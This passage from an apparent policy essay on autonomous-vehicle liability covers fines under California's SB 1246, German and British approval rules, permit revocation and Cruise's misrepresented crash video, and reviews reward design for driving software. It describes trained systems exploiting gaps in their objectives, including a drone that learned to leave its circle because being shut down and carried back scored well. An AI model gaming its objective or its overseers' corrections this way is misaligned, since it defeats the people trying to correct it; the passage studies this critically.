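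A court can fine the company up to $10,000 per vehicle, and this limit is the same whether the vehicle was in the way for 31 minutes or three hours. In setting the fine, the court must consider how long the obstruction lasted, how serious it was, what resulted from it and whether it was a repeat. It may also consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

A separate penalty of up to $5,000 applies each time a company fails to send a technician immediately after a request or after a crash that leaves its car in the way. City attorneys and county counsel bring the cases, and their city or county keeps the money. These rules take effect on 1 July 2028. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a stricter version that the committee examined in June. It would have given companies 5 minutes to remove a vehicle that could still drive and 30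 minutes to remove one that needed a tow. The final law instead requires the DMV to write guidelines on response times.

The law forbids the obstruction, so Cooter would classify the fine as a sanction, but a large company could easily treat it as a price. Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September. Assuming an average fare of $20, it took in about $1 million a day there. At that rate, it would take in enough to cover the maximum fine in about 14 minutes, while a one-day suspension would cost it a hundred times as much as the fine.

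Cities may add their own penalties. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a city supervisor was pressing for local fines. SB 1246 leaves other local enforcement powers in place.

### Conditions of approval in Germany

Germany uses prohibitions to control how a vehicle chooses between victims. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry issued the country's 20 rules in 2017. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 prohibits discrimination between victims based on features such as age, sex and physical condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though programming a vehicle to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risk, such as passengers, must not sacrifice people who do not.

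The commission's rules were only advice, but in 2021 the German parliament put some of them into the Road Traffic Act. A vehicle without a driver needs an operating permit from the federal motor transport authority, and to get one it must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it has to choose between different kinds of harm, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal features. The statute does not include the commission's rule about sacrificing uninvolved people.

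These conditions resolve several of the earlier problem cases without calculating damages. A developer cannot protect a Mercedes from an expensive repair by endangering the driver of a Jeep. It cannot program a vehicle to steer toward a retired man because his death would cost less in damages than a young father's. In the example of the single pedestrian, the duty to reduce harm favours manoeuvre A over B, whatever a court would award for each injury.

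The ban on using personal features probably does not cover the car that drives faster in poor districts, because the ban applies to choices between people in an emergency. That car puts everyone on one street at slightly more risk than everyone on another, and only the general duty to reduce harm covers this.

Compliance is also hard to check. An inspector can search the code for a rule that weighs people by age, but won't find one in a system that learned its bias by copying human drivers. The authority would have to test how the vehicle behaves when it encounters many different people.

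### Authorisation in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle has a company that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the government, acting as regulator, can order the company to correct the fault, order it to put right the loss or inconvenience it has caused, or fine it. The government can also change the authorisation, or suspend or withdraw it, which would stop the vehicles from driving themselves on British roads.

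Individuals can also go to prison under the Act, and their employer cannot take on that penalty for them as it could a fine. It is a crime to give the government false safety information or to withhold information it has required. The maximum sentence is two years, or 14 if the deception leads to a death or serious injury.

The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how it uses these powers.

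### The federal position in the United States

The US government does not issue permits for vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a recall if it later finds a defect. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but not how software should drive.

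NHTSA wants to change this. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, described plans for a rule that would identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and set tests for them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes, and he hopes to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency's first step is to ask for comments, so as of July it had not yet proposed a rule.

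The same month, NHTSA warned robotaxi companies to keep their cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of July, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026). Morrison said that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way. But NHTSA is also trying to get more automated vehicles onto the road, and in June it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive.

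In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough to use. The National Law Review advisory reports that the bill cleared a House subcommittee 12 to 11 and would override conflicting state bans on manufacturing. It would not protect companies from lawsuits. A rival Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on limiting where the vehicles may operate.

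Supporters of permits care most about how much power any federal bill leaves to the states. NHTSA can order a repair, but at present only a state can tell a robotaxi company to stay off the freeway. If Congress took that power from the states without giving NHTSA a similar one, a notice of noncompliance would have few consequences for the company.

### Small fines and long records

Speedway Media paraphrases Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who helped design the "computer driver" proposal, as saying that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. A documented history of violations matters more, in his view, because it lets the DMV act on a pattern instead of a single incident. But Dave Cortese, the state senator behind SB 1246, told CBS News in *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* that the DMV's new rules may not change much about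 how companies operate in the short term.

Koopman is right about the fine, but the record's value depends on how complete it is. Officers can issue a notice only for a violation they see, so a fleet on heavily policed streets will receive more notices than an equally careless fleet elsewhere. A large fleet will also receive more than a small one. The DMV can correct for fleet size, since developers must report their mileage every quarter, but it cannot easily correct for where police patrol.

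A worse gap arises after a traffic stop. The officer leaves the notice in the car, and the rules rely on the developer to forward it to the DMV, even though a company building up a bad record has the most reason not to. (If the officer issues the notice some other way, the DMV gets a copy directly.) The committee's staff complained that the police have no clear way to check that a notice arrived.

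Notices can also raise a developer's costs through the courts. A cyclist who sues over a vehicle's careless right turn could support his claim with earlier notices for the same manoeuvre, if the judge admits them. They would be especially useful in a claim for punitive damages, as evidence that the developer knew about the problem.

It is too early to know whether the notices will work as Koopman hopes. The DMV's most important action since July has been its November ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, but the incidents that preceded the ban were so alarming that the department might well have acted without the notices.

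### Permits that a regulator cannot afford to revoke

A threat to revoke a permit deters only if the developer believes it. By June 2026, California's DMV had taken action against two developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. They were Pony.ai, which lost its permit in 2021 after a test car hit a road divider and a sign, and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

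The DMV's treatment of Cruise shows why a regulator may hesitate to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The department had no formal power to do anything milder than suspend the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

A larger fleet is harder to ban. If California revoked Waymo's permit, many of its passengers there would travel in cars with human drivers instead. If the 92% reduction in injury claims in the Swiss Re and Waymo study is anywhere near correct, revoking the permit would cause more injuries than it prevented unless the fault was very serious. The safer a fleet is on average, the less credible a threat to ban it over a particular kind of bad driving, and developers can see this as well as regulators can.

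Partial restrictions are more credible because they take less away from the public. The freeway ban let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets, yet the company still stopped freeway rides in other states and filed recalls, even though there were no injuries for a court to compensate. This is the best evidence so far for the permit approach, though it is one case, and Waymo might have made the same repairs without the ban. Restrictions also have drawbacks, since some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway presumably now ride there with a human driver.

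### Severe sanctions and concealment

Severe sanctions make concealment more profitable, as large damages multipliers do. In October 2023, the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine over a false one. The permits, which Cruise never recovered, were worth far more than these payments. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, although it also had commercial reasons to stop.

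We can't tell from this case whether fear of losing its permit led Cruise to stop the video. But a regulator can set its sanctions so that developers do better by reporting an incident than by hiding it, unless discovery is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a serious incident leads to a restriction costing the developer $5 million, while hiding it and getting caught leads to revocation, costing $200 million. Hiding then has the lower expected cost only if the chance of discovery is below 5/200, or 2.5%. If the regulator instead revokes the permit for every serious incident, reporting also costs $200 million, so hiding has the lower expected cost unless discovery is certain.

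Economists call this principle marginal deterrence. An authority that uses its heaviest sanction on a lesser wrong has no heavier one left to discourage a greater wrong. The principle applies to driving as well as to reporting. If a developer lost its whole permit because its car entered an emergency zone, it would have no further legal reason, apart from damages, to get the car out quickly or avoid running over a fire hose.

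Pony.ai and Cruise fit the principle fairly well. Nothing in the committee's account suggests that Pony.ai hid its crash, and the company was testing again, with safety drivers, by late 2022. Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again. But the crashes differed so much in severity that honesty may not explain the difference in treatment.

California now requires each car to have a recorder that stores at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and developers must keep the data for three years. This helps with most crashes but would not have helped much with Cruise's, because the dragging came after the impact. Britain's Act also usefully creates inspectors who investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, not to assign blame, as aviation has long done. Engineers are more likely to be open with inspectors who cannot take away the permit.

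### Rules for rare events

Prohibitions work best for situations that come up often. Louis Kaplow, another economist of law, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a precise rule takes a lot of work to write but little to apply, so it is worth writing for frequent conduct. For rare events, it takes less work to set a vague standard, such as reasonable care, and let a court decide afterwards what it required. A flat rule against passing stopped school buses makes sense because robotaxis meet them every day, but nobody can write a rule in advance for every landslide, street parade or police officer waving cars across a solid line.

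Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) similarly criticised an early version of SB 1246 for "rigid, prescriptive rules". The final law partly addresses this criticism by requiring the DMV to consider the location, traffic and type of incident when it writes its guidelines on response times. NHTSA will have less flexibility of this kind because federal law requires it to state its safety standards in objective terms. Its tests will probably cover known failures, such as driving into construction zones, but miss new ones.

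A flat rule can also be wrong in a case nobody foresaw. Suppose a robotaxi's passenger has a heart attack and the only quick route to the hospital crosses an area that the fire department has just closed. The rule keeps the car out, while a human driver would stop and ask a firefighter, who might wave the car through. California's rules allow for something like this by requiring that an official beside the car be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds and tell them where to move it. This helps only if an official is there and has time to talk.

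Prohibitions give no guidance when every option breaks a rule. A car might have to choose between stopping in the path of an ambulance and pulling into a closed emergency zone. The developer has to decide in advance which violation the software should prefer. If it looks to the law, it will find that one violation could lead to a permit restriction and the other to a fine. It is then comparing penalties again, and it will choose well only if the greater harm carries the heavier penalty.

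## The case for changing the machine's objective

Damages, conduct standards and permits all act on the developer, which still has to write software that responds to them. The fourth view focuses on that software. Lawmakers want to prevent injuries, but they can only penalise what someone can describe and measure. Every penalty written in advance is therefore a proxy for what they want, and every proxy leaves something out. A planner that compares ten paths may never come across the omission, but a system that practises for millions of simulated miles probably will. If exploiting the omission improves the system's score, training will reinforce that behaviour.

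Suppose a schedule charges the developer for the exact harm of every death, injury and dented door, but nothing for frightening a cyclist. A planner that uses those charges as its cost function will pass cyclists very closely whenever this saves time and the risk of contact is small. A charge for close passes would stop that, but the car might instead follow a few feet behind the cyclist. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that developers should build objectives that still work when the list of penalties is incomplete.

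### A sanction has to reach the code

Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and fly toward its centre. It improved steadily until it began turning away from the centre and leaving the circle whenever it came near the edge. The engineers eventually traced this to their own tests. Each time the drone had left the circle, they had switched it off and somebody had carried it back inside, so leaving was the best way to reach the middle from near the edge. The engineers meant the shutdown as a correction, but the drone's score did not penalise it. The story comes from a 2014 conference talk and is only an anecdote, but it illustrates the problem.

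A fine can fail in the same way. Lemley and Casey argue that legal remedies deter a robot only if its software takes them into account. People fear prison without reading the sentencing rules. But if a car minimises travel time subject to a limit on crash risk, raising a fine from $1,000 to $10,000 won't change how it drives until an engineer changes its software. If the car's objective is measured in seconds, someone also has to decide how many seconds a dollar is worth.

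This can go wrong in several ways. A company will leave out costs it does not expect to pay, including those it wrongly expects another company to pay. To set a weight for an injury, it has to predict what juries will award, which is already hard when the defendant is human. The programmers are not economists and may resent interference from the legal department. Lemley and Casey add that a buyer might want a car that puts its passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians', though this matters less for robotaxis, which passengers do not own.

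Lemley and Casey still see a role for liability. They want the software's calculations to include the real costs of harm, which puts them close to the full-cost view. But if they are right, even a perfect penalty schedule will not change how a car drives when the developer has built its objective badly.

### What driving researchers rewarded

The best evidence about such objectives comes from academic research, because robotaxi developers rarely publish theirs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on software that learned to drive by trial and error. Its results are now dated and did not cover any commercial fleet.

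In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function gave points for habits as well as outcomes, and 2 more arguably did the same. The habits varied by paper and included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping a distance, steering straight and not changing lanes. Researchers use this technique, called reward shaping, because much of the value of a drive depends on how it ends, so software that has just started learning gets little feedback along the way. But habits that are usually good are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one of the papers, the software for a racing game kept to the middle of the track even where that was not the best line, because it was rewarded for doing so.

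Textbooks on machine learning advise designers to reward the outcomes they want and let the system find out how to achieve them. Supporters of strict liability similarly advise lawmakers to charge for harm rather than set rules of conduct. Designers can also use shaping, which adds rewards as hints to guide the system's learning. Some mathematical forms of shaping are known to leave the best behaviour unchanged. But of the papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, 8 used shaping, and none of those discussed such a guarantee or separated the hints from the true reward.

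Eight of the papers also describe how the rewards were designed. In all 8, the researchers chose some weights, trained the software, looked at how it drove and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. This catches obvious failures, but only in the situations the researchers tried.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues then compared how the reward functions scored two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anybody would prefer the second, but 7 of the 9 reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

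A reward function that gives points for progress can easily score a crash higher than staying parked. Suppose a full trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the route, and a crash subtracts 20. A car that crashes halfway then scores 50 − 20 = 30, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

The other 2 reward functions ranked the trips correctly but failed a stricter test, which uses the indifference point. This is the crash rate at which a reward function rates driving and staying parked as equally good. Let a successful trip of length *d* score *S*, a crash halfway score −*C*, and parking score 0. If the car completes a trip with probability *p*, driving and parking are equally good when

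$$pS-(1-p)C=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{C}{S}.$$

The fraction on the left is the number of successful trips per crash. Each successful trip covers *d* and each crashed one covers half of *d*, so the distance driven per crash is

$$D=\left(\frac{C}{S}+\frac12\right)d.$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 10 km trip scores 100 and a crash halfway scores −50. The reward function ranks the crash below parking, as it should. But *D* is (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km, so driving scores no worse than parking even if the car crashes once every 10 km, or on two trips out of three.

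A sensible standard might be about 800,000 km per crash, which is roughly how far Americans drive for each crash that the police record. Solving for *C* gives

$$C=S\left(\frac{D}{d}-\frac12\right)=100\times 79{,}999.5\approx 8\text{ million}.$$

| Score for a crash halfway | Distance per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|
| −50 | 10 km |
| −1,000 | 105 km |
| −100,000 | about 10,000 km |
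| −8,000,000 | about 800,000 km |

A car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the 9 reward functions. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the 9 was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

Small crash penalties serve a practical purpose. Early in training, driving software crashes the car constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is 8 million points, the software will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with software that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

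An indifference point mainly indicates when a car should stay parked. A system with a weak crash penalty may still drive safely when safety involves no trade-off, but it will accept too much risk to save time. If arriving a minute earlier is worth 1 point, a crash score of −50 makes it worthwhile to accept an extra crash risk of up to 1 in 150 to save that minute. With a crash score of −8 million, the limit is about 1 in 8 million.

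The human crash rate is also a stricter threshold than full-cost liability. Suppose that a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than it costs to run and that the average crash does $100,000 of harm (invented numbers again). A developer that pays for all the harm breaks even at one crash every 5,000 trips, or 50,000 km, which is 16 times the human crash rate. Passengers can usually take a taxi with a human driver instead, so the robotaxi should be compared with that taxi. The higher crash rate would be reasonable if they had no other way to travel.

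Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, including the official value of a statistical life, so that designers would not have to invent weights. They are more doubtful about scoring obedience to the law by the penalties for breaking it. Fines, hours in court and time in prison come in different units, and their total leaves out the harm the violation does to everyone else.

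### Rewards since 2021

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found many of the same faults in newer research. The simplest and most common safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, so a bump at walking pace receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. The software can therefore contain a penalty asymmetry even if the law penalizes both collisions correctly.

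Some researchers have made the penalty depend on what the car hits or how fast it is going. In one version the penalty is proportional to *v*² + 0.5, where *v* is the speed at impact. If *v* is in metres per second, a collision at 15 is penalised about 50 times as heavily as one at 2. This is a clear improvement, although a penalty based on speed alone is the same for hitting a child as for hitting a traffic cone at the same speed.

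Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If each second of waiting carries a small penalty, the total eventually exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. With invented penalties of 0.1 points per second and 50 points per crash, this takes just over eight minutes. The reward functions in two papers penalised hard braking to keep passengers comfortable, which could discourage the car from braking in an emergency. The review found no industry standard that defines safety in a form suitable for a reward function, and no learned driving system that used the RSS formulas for safe distances in its reward.

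More recent work gives some grounds for optimism. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), by Muslimani, Knox and colleagues, proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. In a study of 11 practitioners, access to the measure made them 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that led to good performance. The study was small and did not involve real cars.

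Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving system entirely by having simulated cars practise with one another for 1.6 billion km. They reported an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Learning by trial and error therefore need not produce the reckless driving that the older reward functions would have tolerated. But a simulator also leaves things out, so a good record in one cannot show how the software would treat a harm it does not represent.

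### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies economists' earlier work on similar problems to reward functions. One result it uses comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though test scores are easy to measure.

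An automated vehicle's software can measure travel time to the second, but it can't easily measure whether the car lets others merge and helps traffic flow. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a developer may need to reward speed less than it otherwise would, because a strong reward for speed would outweigh a weak and unreliable reward for cooperation.

The result also implies, awkwardly, that lowering a penalty can sometimes reduce harm. In the earlier hard-braking example, the developer expected to pay $5,000 for a scrape but only $2,000 for a $20,000 collision behind the car. The obvious remedy is to raise the charge for the collision. If nobody can trace such collisions reliably, lowering the charge for the scrape to $1,500 would also make the car choose the scrape.

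Developers would then do too little to prevent scrapes in general. Weakening a good measure to protect a poorly measured task makes sense only if the two tasks compete and neglecting the second would do more harm than the extra scrapes. To judge this, a regulator would need information about the unmeasured harm that it does not have. Better measurement is preferable where possible.

### Contracts with gaps

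In their larger argument, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts. An ideal contract would state what a worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers miss some situations, decide others are not worth the effort, and do not know how to express the rest in a form software can learn from.

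The standard example is a robot that earns points for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function omits vases. A human mover whose contract also omits vases would walk around it. Courts and customs add unwritten terms to her contract, so she would expect to pay for a breakage or lose her job, and she might also feel guilty.

One economic remedy for gaps in a contract is to sell the business to the worker, who then keeps all the profit and bears all the losses, so nobody needs to list the right decisions in advance. Full-cost liability similarly makes a developer bear the cost of the harms its cars cause. Applying this idea to a machine would mean rewarding it for everything its designers care about, which assumes that somebody can write all of that down.

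Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines to learn to predict which actions a community would judge wrong, and to penalise those actions in their objective function. They present this as a research programme, not a working system. Norms vary from place to place, and people disagree about them. For an automated vehicle, the outcome also depends on what the software predicts. If it predicts whether people would condemn an action, it might avoid manoeuvre B in the pedestrian example. If it predicts what a court would make the developer pay, it acts like Holmes's bad man and picks B. The paper describes human common sense as knowledge of "what actions society will sanction", which could refer to either public condemnation or legal liability.

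### Penalties for side effects

Another way to protect the vase is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Its score then has the form

$$\text{score}=\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\text{impact},$$

where *impact* is some measure of how different the room becomes and *λ* is the weight on it. Nobody has to think of vases in advance, because breaking anything counts as a change.

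But moving boxes is also a change, so *λ* has to be small enough for the robot to do its job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the right answer also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody cares about the vase, though the patients may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. Knox and colleagues warn that impact penalties may share the problems of reward shaping, since a small impact is only a rough guide to a good outcome.

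It is unclear what "no impact" would mean on the road. A robot in a room can stand still, but a car at 40 mph will affect what happens next whatever it does. If the designer compares each manoeuvre with staying in lane, swerving counts as a large change and hitting the person ahead may count as none. The penalty would then favour letting a crash happen over swerving to prevent it, an asymmetry that tort law largely avoids. Comparing each manoeuvre with a world in which the car had never set out would remove this bias, but it would also count delivering the passenger as a side effect.

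*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions a different approach, which relies on people having already shaped the world to suit themselves. An undamaged flower bed beside a busy road suggests that drivers have been avoiding it, so a car could infer that it should avoid it too. This only works for things that people have looked after, and a car would learn little from it about a cyclist who appears for only two seconds.

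### Reading a penalty as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) has the machine treat its stated reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than take it literally. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function does not penalise, so a robot that took the function literally would drive into it.

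A robot using inverse reward design considers which true goals would have led Alice to write that function. In the world where she tested it, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores lava produce exactly the same driving, so her choice says nothing about which she meant. Formally, if *w\** is the true set of weights and *w̃* is the set she wrote down, the model assumes

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,V(\tilde w;w^*)\big),$$

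where *V* is how well a robot pursuing *w̃* would do in the test world, judged by *w\**, and *β* is how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible *w\**. The robot then chooses the path that does best under the worst of a sample of likely goals, which keeps it off the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava, after a test world with none. The cautious robot entered the lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the software first sorted each square into a known type of terrain. The literal robot did worse because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot had to make inferences from routes planned on the already sorted map, which made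 it harder to estimate how uncertain it should be.

The idea suits penalty schedules well. Lawmakers wrote wrongful-death rules for human drivers, who do not choose between killing and injuring by comparing awards. A schedule of 1 for death and 4 for injury would have produced much the same human driving as one of 10 and 6, so the first schedule is poor evidence that lawmakers prefer deaths. A car that considers both schedules plausible would compare the two manoeuvres from the earlier example like this:

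| | Cost if the charges are 1 and 4 | Cost if the charges are 10 and 6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 3.7 | 6.4 | **6.4** |
| Manoeuvre B | 2.5 | 8.0 | **8.0** |

The worst case is better for A, so the car picks A even though the literal schedule favours B.

But this depends on the scale of the numbers. If the literal charges were 10 and 40, A would cost 37 and B would cost 25. These would become the worst cases, so the car would pick B. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced a related problem and had to give their planner a reference point before it could sensibly compare rewards.

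The paper acknowledges other limits. A cautious robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. On a road, it might stop for every unusual shadow. The method also assumes simple, additive rewards and fails if the true goal is not among its candidates. The 2023 follow-up repeats the inference as new features appear in successive batches of environments. This suits a fleet that keeps meeting new situations, but the follow-up was also tested only in simple simulated worlds.

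### Prohibitions in code

A developer could instead program a car never to do certain things. Lemley and Casey describe two ways to do this. The programmer can write an "IF, THEN" rule, such as one that keeps the car out of the junction if the light is red, or give entering on red an infinitely negative weight. Either way, the car is programmed not to run the light, however small the fine.

Most prohibitions have exceptions that people understand without being told. A driver may enter a junction on red to escape an oncoming truck, or cross a double yellow line to avoid a child. A programmer has to write down each exception. Whether the car should also cross the line for a dog or a squirrel depends on how likely a head-on collision is, so the programmer still has to weigh harms.

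Infinite weights cause a further problem when outcomes are uncertain. Any trip through a city carries a tiny chance of hitting a pedestrian, and even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty makes the expected penalty infinite. Careful and careless trips then rank as equally bad. Lemley and Casey suggest that a car under an absolute order not to hit pedestrians might avoid ordinary streets altogether and crowd onto freeways.

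Engineers can avoid this by limiting the probability of a collision, for example to 1 in 100 million per kilometre, and letting the car optimise everything else within that limit. But once the car is under the limit, its objective does not reward reducing the risk further, even if doing so would barely affect anything else it optimises. Somebody also has to choose the limit, and the software has to estimate very small probabilities correctly.

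Prohibitions are even harder to impose on software that has already learned to drive. A learned habit may be spread over millions of numbers, leaving no line of code that a court could order the developer to remove. Lemley and Casey note that engineers may not be able to predict how a new prohibition will interact with what the system has learned.

### Ranked rules

If absolute rules are too rigid and weights are hard to set, a developer can rank its rules by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a ranking, called a rulebook, for the cars of nuTonomy, a company then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule includes a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. The car compares two outcomes on the highest rule first, and a lower rule matters only if the higher ones do not distinguish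 between the outcomes. A rulebook can leave the order of some rules open, so that different regions can complete the ranking differently.

If the car's rules rank avoiding collisions first, staying in lane second and comfort third, the car will cross the lane line to avoid a child without needing an explicit exception. Developers do not have to decide how many lane violations equal one injury. The ranking also does not depend on the penalties attached to the rules, so a violation with a small penalty can still rank as the worst.

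Strict priority goes wrong when a small gain on a higher rule brings a large loss on a lower one. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the chance of death and the next is to minimise the chance of severe injury. One manoeuvre has a 10% chance of death and otherwise hurts nobody. The other has a 9.9% chance of death and a 90% chance of severe injury. A strictly ranked system picks the second because its chance of death is slightly lower. With the harm values used earlier, 10 for death and 6 for severe injury, the expected harm is 1.0 for the first manoeuvre and 6.39 for the second.

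The same strictness would keep the car parked, because every trip slightly raises the chance of killing somebody and arriving is a lower priority. A designer can tell the software to ignore very small differences, but then has to decide what counts as very small. If the rulebook does not rank two rules, it may leave the developer to choose between them. If the developer chooses by comparing legal costs, any asymmetry in the law would again affect the car's behavior.

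### Software that obeys the law as such

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when breaking them would benefit the people or companies they serve. The law would also place duties directly on the agents. The paper focuses mainly on software that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, especially for governments, rather than on cars.

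Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary because current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language. A car with such a system might understand that a rule against crossing a double line has an exception for emergencies, even if nobody programmed that exception.

A law-following car is an appealing response to penalty asymmetries because it does not compare penalties. It would not pass a stopped school bus even if the fine were one dollar. Unlike Holmes's bad man, who considers only the penalties for breaking the law, it treats the law itself as a reason to act.

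But much of the law that applies to car crashes does not forbid anything specific. Under strict liability, a developer can owe damages even if its car broke no rule, so this law gives a law-following car no basis for choosing between two lawful manoeuvres. The general duty of reasonable care does cover such choices, and a car that complied with it would pick manoeuvre A. But its software would have to work out what care requires in each case, which is at least as hard for software as it has been for judges.

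A planner also has too little time to consult a statute before choosing each path. A developer could instead have a law-reading system review thousands of recorded or simulated situations beforehand and train the driving software on its verdicts. But those verdicts would be another proxy, and systems trained on proxies still exploit them.

### Who pays for the better objective

Each of these methods could improve how a car drives, but only if developers choose to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that redesigning a fleet's objective costs $3 million and would prevent $20 million of harm. A developer that cares only about money will make the change if it has to pay for all the harm. If it has to pay for only a tenth, the redesign saves it $2 million in liability, which is less than the redesign costs, so it keeps the old objective.

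Even if the redesign were free, a better objective could raise the developer's costs. In the pedestrian example, a car that weighs the real harm picks manoeuvre A, which costs the developer 1.2 more on average than B each time the situation arises. A competitor that kept the cheaper software could charge slightly lower fares.

Juries may add to the problem by punishing developers who state their trade-offs explicitly. Lemley and Casey recall that jurors in earlier car cases were horrified by internal memos that weighed human lives against business costs. A developer that writes a value for a death into its cost function creates similar evidence, even if the value is high and makes the car safer. A rival whose software learned its trade-off from data has no such number for a jury to see. Fear of punitive damages could therefore push developers towards objectives that nobody can read.

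Money is not the only reason to fix a dangerous objective. Many engineers would do it without being paid to, and a developer may worry about its permits and reputation. Lawmakers can also regulate the objective directly, as Germany does in part with its conditions for accident-avoidance systems. But somebody has to check the software to enforce such a rule, and a developer that would save money by breaking the rule has a reason to comply only with its wording.

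The most serious difficulty is that developers have to find a gap in the objective before they can repair it. If a harm such as a close pass never leads to a claim, an engineer who wants to improve the objective may not know that anything needs improving.

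## Do drivers, firms and trained systems exploit unequal penalties?

The problem that all four views address would be minor if hardly anybody exploited the gaps between penalty and harm. Calculations can show that a worse outcome carries a smaller penalty, but not that anyone chooses it for that reason. The evidence is extensive but mixed for human drivers, strong for trained software in general, and thin for the companies that design automated vehicles.

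### Drivers said to kill people they had injured

The best-known claim comes from the American lawyer Geoffrey Sant's article *Why drivers in China intentionally kill the pedestrians they hit* (Slate, September 2015). Sant says that some drivers in China who accidentally injure a pedestrian then drive over the victim again, because a death costs them a single payment of $30,000 to $50,000, while lifetime care for a disabled survivor can cost millions. If he is right, these drivers are making the same choice as in the invented example, where the penalty was 1 for a death and 4 for an injury.

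There is a Chinese saying that it is better to hit to kill than to hit and injure. In the South China Morning Post's *Do some Chinese drivers prefer to kill than just injure pedestrians?*, Sant says he first heard of drivers preferring to kill pedestrians rather than injure them in Taiwan in the 1990s, when a fellow teacher told him that he would do it himself. Sant also cites a 2013 Chinese editorial in which a truck driver called this an "unspoken rule" of his trade.

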